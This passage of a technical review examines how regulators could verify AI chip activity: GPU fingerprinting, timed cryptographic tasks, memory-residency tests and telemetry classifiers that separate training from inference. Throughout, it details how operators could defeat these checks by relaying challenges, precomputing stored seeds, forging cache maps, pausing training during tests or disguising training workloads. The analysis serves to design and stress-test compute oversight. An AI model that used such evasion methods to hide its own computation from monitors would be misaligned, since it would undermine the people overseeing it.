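Tee and Happel expect that telling more chips apart will take more fingerprints per chip. If two chips had a 1 per cent chance of matching on one seed, and the seeds were independent, the chance of matching on five would be 1 in 10 billion. Checking five seeds would take 14.5 seconds. But chips that behave alike on one seed may well behave alike on others, and a test with two seeds cannot measure how often this happens.

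Checking a claimed identity is less demanding, but it requires a cut-off, which a search for the closest match does not provide. If the cut-off is strict, the verifier would reject genuine chips on a bad run. If genuine chips failed 1.5 per cent of the time, which the interval for two runs still allows, daily checks of 100,000 chips would produce 1,500 false alarms a day. A loose cut-off would let more impostors pass, and the operator can choose which chip to substitute. If 1 per cent of other H200s could pass as a given chip, an operator with 300 to choose from would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes.

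The operator gains little by leaving one H200 behind for each one it removes, but it gains much more if a single accelerator loaded with many extracted keys can respond in place of many registered chips. The verifier can make this harder by challenging all the chips at once, because each run occupies a whole chip for 2.9 seconds.

### Why a slow task blurs location

The fingerprint also makes it harder to locate the chip from its response time. The verifier has to subtract the time the task takes, so any uncertainty about that time becomes uncertainty about distance. A 1 per cent variation in a 2.9-second task is 29 ms. The signal travels at 200 km per millisecond and has to go both ways, so 29 ms corresponds to 29 × 200 / 2 = 2,900 km.

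In the earlier example, an operator moved an accelerator from Singapore to Shenzhen, 2,600 km away, and left behind a small computer holding the accelerator's key. The small computer cannot run the race, but it can forward the seed to Shenzhen and return the genuine fingerprint about 26 ms late. If honest replies vary by 29 ms, the verifier may not notice the delay.

Golden and colleagues found that the timing of repeated runs on one GPU varied by 0.98 to 6.46 per cent. Over 2.9 seconds, that would amount to a distance error of 2,800 to 18,700 km. They timed matrix multiplications, so the counter race may vary less or more. To locate a chip to within 100 km, the verifier would have to know the running time to within 1 ms, or 0.03 per cent.

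Repeating the test and using only the fastest reply would remove some accidental delays. It wouldn't help if the operator had made the program faster, for instance by running the chip above its normal clock speed, which Tee and Happel mention. A gain of 5 per cent would save 145 ms, enough to hide a move of 14,500 km. A shorter task would help more. If the 150-millisecond lock test worked equally well on data-centre chips, a 1 per cent variation would correspond to only 150 km.

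*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) avoids the problem by measuring network delay separately from the fingerprint. They placed one rented accelerator within 44 km of its claimed data centre. They argue that the fingerprint also rules out a relay, because a stand-in would have a different cache map. However, the host computer answered the network probes without involving the accelerator, so a computer at the claimed site could answer them while the fingerprint came from a chip on another continent. Putting both measurements in one certificate prevents later changes to them but doesn't prove they came from the same place.

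### Temperature, age and transport

The verifier records a chip's fingerprint before the chip is sold, so the fingerprint must still be recognisable after transport, repeated restarts, high temperatures and years of ageing. Tee and Happel list all four as matters for further research.

In earlier work, changes in operating conditions reduced accuracy in some tests but not in others. Laor and colleagues saw no effect from temperatures between 26.4 and 37 °C, but restarting a group of ten computers reduced accuracy to 50.3 per cent, compared with 93 per cent in their main test of the group. Some of the computers kept their fingerprints, while the fingerprints of others changed markedly with each restart. An update to the Chrome browser also reduced accuracy, from about 90 to about 60 per cent, but it recovered when the researchers added fingerprints from the new version to the training data.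 Updating GPU drivers in a data centre might have a similar effect. Hohentanner and colleagues analysed more than two million fingerprints and report that the counter method's accuracy remained stable under various device conditions.

Cache maps seem steadier still. Alpay and Alpay kept a GPU fully loaded for six hours and took 358 maps, each of which had a correlation of more than 0.999 with the first. But they compared chips from two different products, so their results do not show that cache maps can distinguish two chips of the same model. Alpay and Başaran found that the average delay of each SM was unchanged after an hour at full load, although the finer detail shifted. They had trained a program on an idle chip to recognise individual SMs. It was right only 8.5 per cent of the time under load, and 91.4 per cent after they retrained it on a loaded chip.

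Measurements over one hour or six hours do not show how ageing affects a chip's fingerprint. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026), which concerns reconfigurable chips, lists ageing, temperature and supply voltage as causes of altered responses. It recommends choosing the most stable parts of the response at registration and using a longer fingerprint if necessary. A verifier could also update the stored fingerprint after each successful check to follow slow changes, but an operator might then gradually introduce the pattern of a substitute chip.

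### Can anyone compute the answer without the chip?

The scheme assumes that an operator cannot work out the right response in time without the registered chip. Tee and Happel call this a difficult condition and do not claim to have met it. The history of purpose-built physical unclonable functions (PUFs) gives reason for caution.

In the best-known design, the arbiter PUF, two electrical signals travel through a series of stages, and a circuit at the end registers which arrives first. Each bit of the challenge determines whether the two paths cross at one stage. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, write the response as:

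r = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N)

Here each w is the small difference in delay that manufacturing left at one stage, and each x is +1 or −1, depending on the challenge. N numbers describe the device completely, even though its responses look unpredictable. An attacker who has seen a modest number of challenges and responses can estimate them with standard statistical methods and then predict the response to a new challenge.

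Designers responded with more complicated circuits, and attackers learned to predict those as well. Fei and colleagues cite a 2018 design that attackers broke in 2020 and a 2020 design that they broke in 2024. Some of these devices had passed the usual tests of randomness and uniqueness. Fei and colleagues add that researchers who build security systems on PUFs usually assume resistance to such attacks without demonstrating it. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) therefore recommends testing a PUF by attacking it and reporting how many challenges and responses the attacker needed to reach a given accuracy.

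The counter race may be harder to model than an arbiter PUF, because many SMs compete over many rounds. But the operator owns the chip and can run the program with seeds it chooses, almost 30,000 times a day at 2.9 seconds each. The operator's predictions don't have to be exact, because the verifier has to tolerate the chip's own noise. A simulation could also skip the waiting times built into the race.

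Alpay and Başaran found that one number for each SM and one for each part of the cache account for 87 per cent of the variation in an L40's delays, and a second number for each raises this to 98 per cent. This regularity helps to recognise a chip whose operator is honest, but it also makes the cache map easy to forge, because any computer could store a table of these numbers. If the same delays largely decided the counter race, an attacker might be able to simulate the race from the table.

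The stored seeds are another weak point. Checking a chip daily for five years takes 1,826 seeds, and registering them at eight runs each would occupy the chip for almost 12 hours. An operator who obtained the list could run all the seeds once in about an hour and a half, save the answers on a small computer, and ship the chip away. The verifier would therefore have to keep the register secret, whereas a register of public keys can be open to everyone.

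Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an operator who has defeated the known ones might still be caught by a new one. However, a new program can identify a chip only if the verifier has already run it on that chip under trusted conditions. The verifier would therefore have to write most of these programs before the sale and keep them secret for the chip's working life, or send inspectors to register the chips again.

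## What can timed tasks reveal when no reading can be trusted?

Attestation and fingerprinting help identify a chip, but neither shows whether it is busy. The chip's counters show this, but a dishonest operator can falsify them. Monfared and colleagues therefore look for signs of activity that a verifier could observe even if both the host and the chip report false data.

The verifier sends the chip fresh tasks and times its answers. The time depends on the type of chip and on what else the chip is running, because programs on the same chip compete for its arithmetic units and memory. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with other work or is weaker than the prover claims.

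*SAGE* (2022) describes an earlier timed test for untrusted GPUs, in which a program computes a checksum of its own code. Any change to the program either slows it noticeably or makes the checksum wrong, so a correct checksum returned on time shows that the GPU is running the unaltered program. However, the verifier's software runs in an enclave, a protected area of the host computer. Monfared and colleagues, whose method doesn't need an enclave, point out that attackers have repeatedly broken such enclaves.

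*Identifying AI Chips and Detecting Reinforcement Learning from Hardware Telemetry* tests four tasks on two Nvidia data-centre GPUs, the older T4 and the H100. Each task stresses a different part of the chip.

### Hash puzzles

In a hash puzzle, the verifier sends a random number, called a salt, and asks for an input x that satisfies:

H(salt, x) < target

The output of the hash function H looks random, so the chip has to try inputs on thousands of parallel threads until one works. The verifier can check the answer with a single hash. Halving the target doubles the expected number of attempts. Monfared and colleagues use Argon2id, a hash function that needs a lot of memory for each attempt (here 1 MB), which makes the puzzle expensive to solve on ordinary processors or purpose-built hashing chips.

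If the chip makes R attempts per second and each succeeds with probability p, it finds an average of λ = R × p solutions per second and needs an average of 1/λ seconds for each. The average time therefore measures the chip's total hashing speed, but luck makes individual times vary widely. A chip that has searched for a minute without success is no closer to a solution than when it started. On a T4, 1,000 puzzles took an average of 18.8 seconds each, but half took less than 13.2 seconds. Across four successive difficulty settings, the average roughly doubled at each step, from 18.6 to 41.9, 73.6 and 137.7 seconds.

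The researchers then ran language models on the same T4 while it solved puzzles. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, raised the average time from 19.0 to 33.3 seconds. Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion, raised it to 51.6 seconds.

### When to accept the answers

To turn these times into a decision, the verifier sets a minimum rate, λ_min, at which the chip must solve puzzles. It runs several rounds, subtracts an allowance for network delay, and accepts the chip if:

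mean round time ≤ 1 / λ_min

Suppose the verifier requires one solution every 20 seconds, so λ_min is 0.05 per second. The idle T4 meets the requirement, averaging 19.0 seconds per solution, but the T4 running TinyLlama or Qwen does not.

With only 20 rounds, though, luck would push an idle T4's mean above 20 seconds in about 38 per cent of tests. In an appendix, Monfared and colleagues give a more careful rule, which limits the total time S over n rounds:

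S ≤ χ² / (2 × λ_min) + n × t₀

Here t₀ is the network allowance per round, and χ² is a value from a table of the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. The value depends on the error rate, which is how often the verifier is willing to reject a chip that only just meets the minimum. For 20 rounds and an error rate of 5 per cent, χ² is 55.8. The limit is then 55.8 / 0.1 = 558 seconds, or about 27.9 seconds per round, plus the network allowance.

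If solution times follow the same exponential distribution under load, the chances of passing a 20-round test are:

| State of the T4 | Simple rule (20 s) | Appendix rule (27.9 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 62% | 97% |
| Running TinyLlama | 2% | 24% |
| Running Qwen2.5-7B | Below 0.1% | Below 1% |

The looser limit protects honest operators, but a chip running TinyLlama would pass about one test in four. More rounds would reduce both kinds of error, though 20 rounds already take more than six minutes on an idle T4.

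### Verifiable delay functions

A verifiable delay function removes most of the luck. It is a calculation whose steps must run one after another, but whose result is quick to check. The version that Monfared and colleagues use starts with a number g and squares it T times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N:

y = g^(2^T) mod N

Squaring g = 4 three times modulo N = 77 gives 16, 25 and 9. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot speed up the chain. Someone who knows the prime factors of N (here 7 and 11) could take a shortcut, so the prover must not learn them.

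The chip also returns a short proof, which saves the verifier from repeating all the squarings. A hash of the puzzle and its answer determines a prime number q. The chip divides 2^T by q, raises g to the whole-number part of the result, and returns this as π. If r is the remainder of the division, the verifier checks that:

π^q × g^r = y (mod N)

In the small example, let q be 3. Dividing 2³ by 3 gives 2 with a remainder of 2, so π is 4² = 16. The verifier computes 16³ × 4² = 65,536, which leaves the expected remainder of 9 when divided by 77.

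A single chain would leave most of a GPU idle, so the researchers ran 256 at once. The time for the batch measures how fast the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units can perform sequential work. On a T4, batches of three increasing lengths took 5.2, 10.3 and 20.4 seconds, and the times for the shortest had a spread of 0.018 seconds. In another test, a batch took 5.13 seconds on the idle chip and between 6.04 and 9.25 seconds while a language model was also running. Even the smallest delay is about fifty times the spread, so one five-second batch could reveal activity that six minutes of hash puzzles might miss.

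However, the chains are independent, so a prover could divide them among several machines. Monfared and colleagues rate this outsourcing as medium difficulty, compared with high for hash puzzles.

### Matrix multiplication

The delay function does not use tensor cores, the GPU's matrix units that perform most of the computation in language models. For the third task, the chip derives two random-looking matrices A and B from the verifier's seed and computes their product C. It then hashes C together with the seed. If the hash is below a limit, the chip has solved the puzzle. Otherwise, it derives new matrices and tries again. Each attempt succeeds with probability 2^−d, where d is the difficulty.

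The verifier can check C without repeating the multiplication. It picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with n rows and columns, this takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing C in the usual way takes n³. A wrong product passes one check with a probability of at most 1/2. Monfared and colleagues use five checks, and a wrong product passes all of them with a probability of at most 1/32. GPUs round their results, so A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when C is correct, and the verifier has to allow for this.

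On an H100, puzzles using matrices of 32,768 rows and columns took an average of 0.238 seconds at one difficulty and 1.321 seconds at another. In another test, the puzzles averaged 2.26 seconds on an idle chip and 3.00, 3.80 and 4.69 seconds when run alongside language models, with larger models causing longer delays.

These times do not fit the published formula. One multiplication of this size takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP, or 0.07 seconds at the H100's top speed, so the chip could make about 30 attempts in 2.26 seconds. The stated difficulty of 10 would require 2^10, or 1,024, attempts on average, so the experiment must have used a different scale. The measured slowdown still shows that the task is sensitive to competing work, but a verifier could not use the formula to predict how long the task should take on an H100.

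Sending the answer also takes time. At four bytes per number, C occupies 4.3 GB, which would take 3.4 seconds to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. That is longer than solving the puzzle takes, so a distant verifier would need smaller matrices or a trusted computer on site.

### Is the data still in the chip's memory?

The fourth task tests where the chip keeps its data. The verifier first fills part of the chip's memory with random data that the prover cannot compress. Monfared and colleagues used a block of 60 GB on an H100, which typically has 80 GB. At an unpredictable moment, the verifier sends fresh nonces, and the chip must compute Argon2id hashes that draw on the block. If the operator has moved the block to the host computer to make room for something else, the chip has to fetch the data over a much slower link. The extra delay is roughly:

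ΔT ≈ S / B

S is the amount of data the chip has to fetch, and B is the speed of the link. In the experiment, using remote instead of local data added more than 350 milliseconds. Qwen2.5-72B was too large to fit beside the block, so part of the block had to go in the host's memory, and the reply came visibly later than with smaller models.

The test limits how much memory other work can use, but it doesn't detect work that fits in the remaining 20 GB. A thousand such chips would have 20 terabytes free. A prover could also move a small part of the block to the host. The H100's link to its host carries about 60 GB per second, so fetching 1 GB would add about 17 milliseconds, which ordinary variation in network delay could hide.

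The researchers drew the interval between tests uniformly at random from 0 to 120 seconds and saw no practical advantage in other schedules. But under this schedule a prover is safest just after a test. If it removes the block for the first 10 seconds after each test, the next test has a 10/120, or 8 per cent, chance of catching it. That chance would be 15 per cent if the intervals followed an exponential distribution with the same average of 60 seconds. Even with the original schedule, the chance of catching this prover at least once in 30 tests, which take about half an hour, is 93 per cent.

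The researchers also tried to tie the memory test to a particular chip model. Before the test, the chip scrambles the block with a key derived from its model's rounding errors, so a chip of another model would give a wrong answer.

### What the tasks cost

Monfared and colleagues ran each task for ten minutes alongside a running language model. The three computing tasks ran continuously, raised power draw, used memory and slowed the model's output. The memory test ran only occasionally and had a negligible effect on power and speed, but its data occupied most of the chip's memory. An operator whose model needs that memory would have to use a smaller model or more chips.

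| Task | Part of the chip under test | Idle chip | Chip running a language model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | General arithmetic units and memory | 19.0 s (T4) | 33.3–51.6 s | Power, memory and output speed |
| Delay function | General arithmetic units | 5.13 s (T4) | 6.04–9.25 s | Power, memory and output speed |
| Matrix puzzle | Tensor cores | 2.26 s (H100) | 3.00–4.69 s | Power, memory and output speed |
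| Memory test | The chip's own memory | Fast if the data is local | Over 350 ms later if the data is in host memory | 60 GB of memory |

### What a fast or slow answer means

A correct, on-time answer shows that hardware of at least the required speed was available, but not which chip did the work. Monfared and colleagues accept that another GPU of the same model could answer in a chip's place. A newer GPU could also finish the task quickly, use the spare time for other work, and delay its reply to look like an older one. A separate test of the chip's type could help, since Alpay and Alpay distinguished three generations of Nvidia accelerators by how long each took to access different parts of memory.

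A slow answer is harder to interpret, because the operator may have delayed it deliberately or the network may be congested. Even if the chip is busy, the delay does not show what it is doing. The language models in these experiments were running inference, so the experiments did not directly compare inference with training. A verifier that allows inference would have to expect slow answers from honest operators, and a prover could replace some of the inference with training that puts a similar load on the chip. It could also pause the training during a short test and resume afterwards. Continuous testing would make pausing pointless, but it would slow permitted work.

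Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proof of what a chip has computed. They did not set formal thresholds for each type of hardware or measure how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss a violation.

### Leaving no room for other work

Timed tasks give clearer evidence when the chip is not supposed to do anything else. A verifier could then keep it so busy with tasks that it has no capacity left for training. Scher and Thiergart note that cryptocurrency mining already works somewhat like this, because the solutions to its hash puzzles can confirm that chips declared as miners are mining. The verifier could count such confirmed uses in the comparison of declared and total computing that Baker and colleagues propose. That comparison can be unreliable because programs often repeat calculations to save memory, so a job calculated to need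 10^25 FLOP might actually take 1.5 × 10^25.

The LessWrong research note *notes on software based compute usage verification* describes a timed task for chips that should be idle. The verifier fills a chip's memory with its own data and asks questions about the data so rapidly that the chip has no time for other work. The author calls the scheme very brittle because the prover might keep the data on a disk or let the host's processor answer, and the author had not checked whether an H100's specifications would rule this out. Questions based on matrix multiplication would make it harder for the host's processor to keep up. The note also sketches a version that would allow useful work, but this version relies on disguising the permitted program with cryptography, which would slow the program enormously.

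The author doubts that the problem needs a software solution. Inspectors can tell from a large data centre's power and cooling use whether it is switched off. If the United States and China wanted to keep some chips running, they could put them in a shared data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would set up each chip together.

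## How well do on-chip counters separate training from inference?

A timed task can show only that a chip is busy. The chip's own counters hold more information about what it is doing. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second and tested whether the readings alone show that a chip is training a model. Their results assume that the readings are genuine. In *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman acknowledges that a prover could fake them and plans to add sensors outside the chip.

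### Earlier classifiers

Researchers first classified such readings to help people run data centres. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) invited others to build programs that recognise computing jobs from recordings of a supercomputer. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022) reports that the machine had 224 servers, each with two Nvidia V100 accelerators, and that the recordings exceed 2.1 terabytes. The labelled jobs were all AI training, so the challenge tested whether programs could tell one kind of training from another, not whether they could tell training from inference. The machine's users also had no reason to disguise their work.

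*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* comes closer to a verifier's problem, describing a program built only from power readings taken while Llama language models were training. The program rated the training of Qwen, another family of language models, as similar to Llama training, and inference as much less similar. But it also rated the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, as very different. A verifier looking for any kind of training would need examples of many kinds of training.

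### Why one measurement is not enough

A simpler approach would be to find one quantity that is always higher in training than in inference. A natural candidate is arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory:

arithmetic intensity = operations / bytes moved

When a language model generates a reply for one user, the chip has to read every weight from memory to produce each token. If a weight takes up two bytes and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition, the intensity is 2 operations / 2 bytes = 1 operation per byte. When the chip processes a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it can read each weight once and use it 1,000 times, so the intensity is close to 1,000 if the chip moves little other data. Training also has high intensity because it processes many tokens together.

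High intensity therefore distinguishes training from slow, token-by-token generation, but not from prompt processing. Rahman and Tajdari confirmed this on an H100 with 286 configurations that did not train a model, including language models processing prompts or generating text and image models working on batches of different sizes. Of these, 101 (35.3 per cent) had intensities within the range that the researchers had measured for training.

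The test cases were deliberately difficult, so a real data centre might not produce false alarms 35 per cent of the time. But the overlap is large enough to rule out a simple cut-off, because one low enough to catch all training would also flag much ordinary inference.

### From readings to features

The classifier instead looks at how the nine counters change over time. These counters cover utilisation, memory, power, temperature, clock speeds and traffic with the host computer. A 30-second window contains 270 readings, which the program turns into 166 numbers, called features, that summarise the window.

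| Type of feature | Example | What it can indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Average power, highest memory use | How hard the chip is working and how large the job is |
| Variation | Standard deviation divided by the average | Whether the work is steady or comes in bursts |
| Autocorrelation | Similarity between power now and power five seconds ago | Whether a pattern repeats after that delay |
| Periodicity | The strongest regular cycle in the power readings | Regular pauses in a long job |
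| Memory growth | Change in memory use, and time until it levels off | A program setting aside memory as it starts |
| Activity | Share of idle time, number of switches between idle and busy | Requests arriving at irregular moments |

The program calculates 13 statistics of level and variation for each of the nine counters, which gives 117 of the features. It also calculates autocorrelation for utilisation, power and memory at delays of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds, which adds another 15.

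Autocorrelation at a delay of k seconds compares each reading x with the one k seconds later, after subtracting the average m:

r(k) = sum of (x_t − m)(x_(t+k) − m) / sum of (x_t − m)²

Suppose a chip draws 400 watts for four seconds, drops to 200 watts for one second, and repeats. Over a long recording, the autocorrelation at five seconds is 1, because every reading matches the one five seconds earlier. At one or two seconds it is −0.25. If the chip drew the same average power with dips at random moments, the autocorrelation at five seconds would be close to zero.

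One reading a second is too slow to follow a cycle shorter than two seconds, and many training steps are shorter than that. The classifier therefore often has to rely on slower changes and on the combined effect of many steps.

### Two decisions in a row

Rahman and Tajdari classify each window with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the window's features, such as whether memory use rose by more than a certain amount, and ends with a label. The algorithm builds each tree from a different random sample of the examples and considers only a random selection of features for each test, so the trees make different mistakes. The forest combines the results of its 400 trees into an estimated probability that the window contains training.

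The researchers propose using a version with two such forests. The first classifies work as AI or non-AI, and the second classifies the AI work as training or inference.

A single forest with three possible labels could classify a window as "something else" even when AI work was more likely. For example, if it gave a window a 33 per cent chance of being training, 32 per cent of being inference and 35 per cent of being something else, the label would be "something else" despite the 65 per cent chance of AI work. With two stages, the window would go on to the second forest.

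The first forest uses all the features, because absolute levels help separate AI from other work. AI jobs often need a lot of memory and keep the matrix units busy for long periods. The second forest leaves out the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed.

The second forest uses ratios, variation, autocorrelation and cycles instead of absolute levels, for two reasons. First, the same level means different things on different chips. A job that uses 40 GB fills the smaller A100 but takes up only about a fifth of a B200's 192 GB. A forest that learned that training uses about 40 GB would have learned something about its examples rather than about training. Second, a prover can adjust a level to match permitted work more easily than it can reproduce the whole pattern over time.

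### Accuracy on known and unknown chips

The researchers made 1,404 recordings, or runs, on nine Nvidia GPU models from four generations. The models range from a laptop GPU to the B200, and the largest machines had eight chips. The recordings total about 117 hours of GPU time.

| Type of work | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 |
| Disguised training | 421 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Non-AI work and idle chips | 185 |

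For the main test, the researchers divided the runs into five groups, built the classifier from four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every group. They kept all windows from each run in the same group because the classifier might otherwise have recognised a run from a neighbouring window.

With 30-second windows, the classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate. It caught 98.9 per cent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other windows as training. A program that always answered "training" would have been right for about 62 per cent of the runs. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, reached 89.8 per cent. The gap between the two methods suggests that combinations of features matter, such as unsteady power together with growing memory use.

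Rahman and Tajdari also write that the classifier was 100 per cent accurate on new, undisguised work when built from examples on all nine GPU models. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.06 per cent false positive rate, which is the safer figure for planning. All the disguised runs were training, so every false positive was an error on undisguised inference or non-AI work.

Another test left one GPU model at a time out of the training data and measured the classifier's accuracy on that model. Accuracy was 100 per cent for eight of the nine models. For the B200, the paper gives 99.4 per cent in one place and 99.8 per cent in another. These scores are higher than the 98.2 per cent from the main test, even though an unfamiliar chip should make the task harder, so the two tests probably used different mixes of work. Many of the programs run on the excluded chip were probably also in the training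 data, since the researchers ran much of the same work on several GPU models.

Variety among the example chips was important. A classifier built from one data-centre chip model was usually more than 90 per cent accurate on another, but classifiers built from a single consumer GPU often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips, worse than chance.

Window length made little difference to accuracy, which was 98.15 per cent with five-second windows, 98.81 per cent with ten-second windows, and between 98.2 and 99.0 per cent with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. A five-second window has only five readings of each counter, so the program cannot calculate autocorrelation at lags of five seconds or more. Long cycles therefore seem to add little to overall accuracy, though they may still help with particular kinds of work.

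All these tests ran within single servers and used only Nvidia GPUs released since 2020.

### Disguised training

Half of the difficulty is detecting training that someone has tried to hide. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise and rebuilt the classifier after each round. The original classifier, built only from ordinary workloads, caught between 0% and 100% of the disguised training, depending on the family. Once they added examples of a disguise, the rebuilt classifier caught that disguise every time.

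To estimate how it would handle a new disguise, they left out one family at a time. The results differ greatly from the overall accuracy:

| What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over the whole collection, with known disguises among the examples | 98.2% |
| Average detection of an unseen disguise, for the 18 families whose designers had no access to the classifier | 95.2% |
| Average detection of an unseen disguise, for all 20 families | 92.2% |
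| Detection of the weakest family | 42.6% |

Two later sources misreport the 98.2 per cent figure. Gargiulo and Kulp give it as the average for unseen disguises across all 20 families, but the correct figure is 92.2 per cent. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a LessWrong post, presents 98.2 per cent as the accuracy for an honest operator, but almost half the training runs in the collection were disguised.

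Even the 92.2 per cent average does not measure how often a real prover would get caught. It gives equal weight to 20 families that the researchers happened to invent, while a prover would look for the one most likely to work. Five of the 20 had detection rates below 90 per cent, and the two lowest were 42.6 and 59.1 per cent.

The weakest result came from the final round, in which the attacker could study the previous classifier's internal workings. The researchers compare this to a developer stealing the detector from the regulator. Keeping the classifier secret would therefore help the verifier, but it would also stop outsiders from checking it for errors. Secrecy alone would not be enough, because the 59.1 per cent result came from a family whose designers had no access to the classifier's internal workings.

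The classifier did much better when the training used several chips. It caught at least 99.6 per cent in each of the four multi-chip families, even when it had no examples of that family. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the classifier detecting data exchanges over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could only have detected its side effects, such as changes in power or utilisation while a chip waits for data. The result is encouraging because large models need many chips, but four families on machines with at most eight chips are limited evidence about clusters with thousands.

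### Does training have to use more energy?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the verifier has a lasting advantage because training needs more energy than inference. For a model with N weights, the usual estimates are:

inference operations ≈ 2 × N × tokens

training operations ≈ 6 × N × tokens

The verifier can only use this threefold difference if it knows the number of tokens and the size of the model.

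In one hour, a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second could train a model with 7 billion weights on about 34 million tokens, or use the model to process about 103 million prompt tokens. The total number of operations is the same in both cases, so the energy use could be similar.

If the verifier knew that the chip had processed only 34 million tokens, an hour of full-power work would need an explanation, because inference on that many tokens should take about 20 minutes. However, the token count would normally come from the prover's own records. The prover could explain the extra energy by claiming to have served three times as many tokens, or a model three times as large.

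The energy used per operation also varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured it for matrix multiplications on an A100. It varied about twofold within one 16-bit number format, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied, and about 25-fold across different formats and data.

If inference used 1 to 2 units of energy per token, training would use 3 to 6, so a twofold variation alone would not hide the difference. With a 25-fold variation, inference could use 1 to 25 units and training 3 to 75, so most of the ranges would overlap. The verifier would have to know the number format as well as the model and the number of tokens.

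Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres, where training drew more power than inference. These measurements support using power as a clue, but not necessarily Rahman and Tajdari's explanation for the difference. Generating text one token at a time often leaves the arithmetic units idle while they wait for data from memory, which can lower power draw even if the chip is always in use. Prompt processing keeps these units much busier.

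The energy argument does not explain the second forest's success either, because that forest does not receive the chip's average power. The researchers added a total-energy feature in the third round, but in a window of fixed length, total energy is average power multiplied by time. The second forest must rely mostly on how the readings vary.

Measured energy use can still put an upper limit on how much training took place. A chip that used little power for a month could not have completed a month of full-speed training. High power use does not prove training, because the chip may have spent the month on permitted inference.

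### The cost of more detailed counters

More detailed measurements might separate these cases better, but collecting them can add a lot of overhead. *Wave* (Xu, Gong et al., 2026) uses Nsight Compute, an Nvidia tool for examining individual GPU operations, to check a model's size during inference. Its code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes one check for whether a cloud provider is running a model at least as large as it claims, and another for whether a model stays below a size limit. *Wave* tests the method on two consumer GPUs and an H100.

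According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave reads 24 counters and identifies types of inference with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. This is not comparable with their 98.2 per cent, because Wave distinguishes one kind of inference from another. They put its extra running time at 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so a job would take 13 to 54 times as long. Under continuous measurement, 10,000 chips would do as much work as 185 to 770 chips normally do.

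Short checks would be more practical. Measuring one second's worth of work every hour would add 12 to 53 seconds, or about 0.3 to 1.5 per cent of the hour. But the prover would notice the slowdown, and a short check could miss training at other times. Reading NVML counters has no noticeable effect on the chip's work, so a verifier can do it continuously. Rahman and Tajdari suggest adding other counters that data centres can already collect, such as matrix-unit activity and NVLink traffic.

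### False alarms in a large fleet

Even a small false positive rate causes problems when a verifier monitors many chips. Suppose 10,000 chips are all doing permitted work. With a false positive rate of 3.06 per cent, the classifier would flag about 306 chips in every 30-second window. A day has 2,880 separate windows, so the verifier would receive about 880,000 false flags a day.

If 100 of the 10,000 chips were training instead, the classifier would flag about 99 of them and 303 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in four would be correct.

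The verifier could wait for repeated flags before it acts. Kimpson, who measured the supply current of a GPU and did not use its counters, set an alarm to start only after the detector flagged three of five consecutive windows. If errors in different windows were independent, the chance of a false alarm under this rule would be:

10 × 0.0306³ × 0.9694² + 5 × 0.0306⁴ × 0.9694 + 0.0306⁵ ≈ 0.00027

For 10,000 chips, that is about 2.7 false alarms in a set of five windows, down from 306 flags in a single window. The improvement disappears if the classifier always misreads the same jobs:

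| Rule | Chips wrongly flagged if errors are independent | Chips wrongly flagged if the same jobs always cause errors |
|---|---|---|
| One window | 306 | 306 |
| Three of five windows | 2.7 | 306 |
| Five of five windows | 0.0003 | 306 |

Real errors probably fall between the two columns. Rahman and Tajdari start a new 30-second window every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their readings. Separate windows would avoid this overlap, but a chip may run the same program for days. If an inference program resembles training in some way, another minute of readings will contain the same misleading pattern.

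In an extreme case, Kimpson found that some classifiers built from other recordings labelled every window of permitted prompt processing as training. An alarm would have gone off even if it had required a hundred flagged windows.

Rahman and Tajdari report a false positive rate of 3.06 per cent, measured by window. Their collection has 537 inference and non-AI runs, so the classifier could have misread about 16 runs from beginning to end or made occasional errors in hundreds of them. Repeated checks would remove most of the occasional errors but would not correct a run that is always misread. The number of false alarms per chip per day would be more useful to a verifier than the rate per window. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* includes a test of this kind, which counts errors over a day-long run.

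The verifier could also look at the total number of flags. If errors on different chips were independent, the number of false flags among 10,000 permitted chips would usually stay within about 35 of 306. With 100 chips in training, the expected total would rise to about 402, and the increase would be noticeable even if the verifier could not tell which flags were correct. But a change in permitted work could also raise the total. A new service that raised the false positive rate from 3 to 4 per cent would bring it to about 400 without any training.

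For jobs that the classifier always misclassifies, investigating them would help more than repeating the test. The 306 flagged chips might be running only a few different programs. An inspector could examine each program once, confirm that it is permitted, and add recordings of it to the classifier's examples. The inspector would need to repeat this as the operator changed its software.

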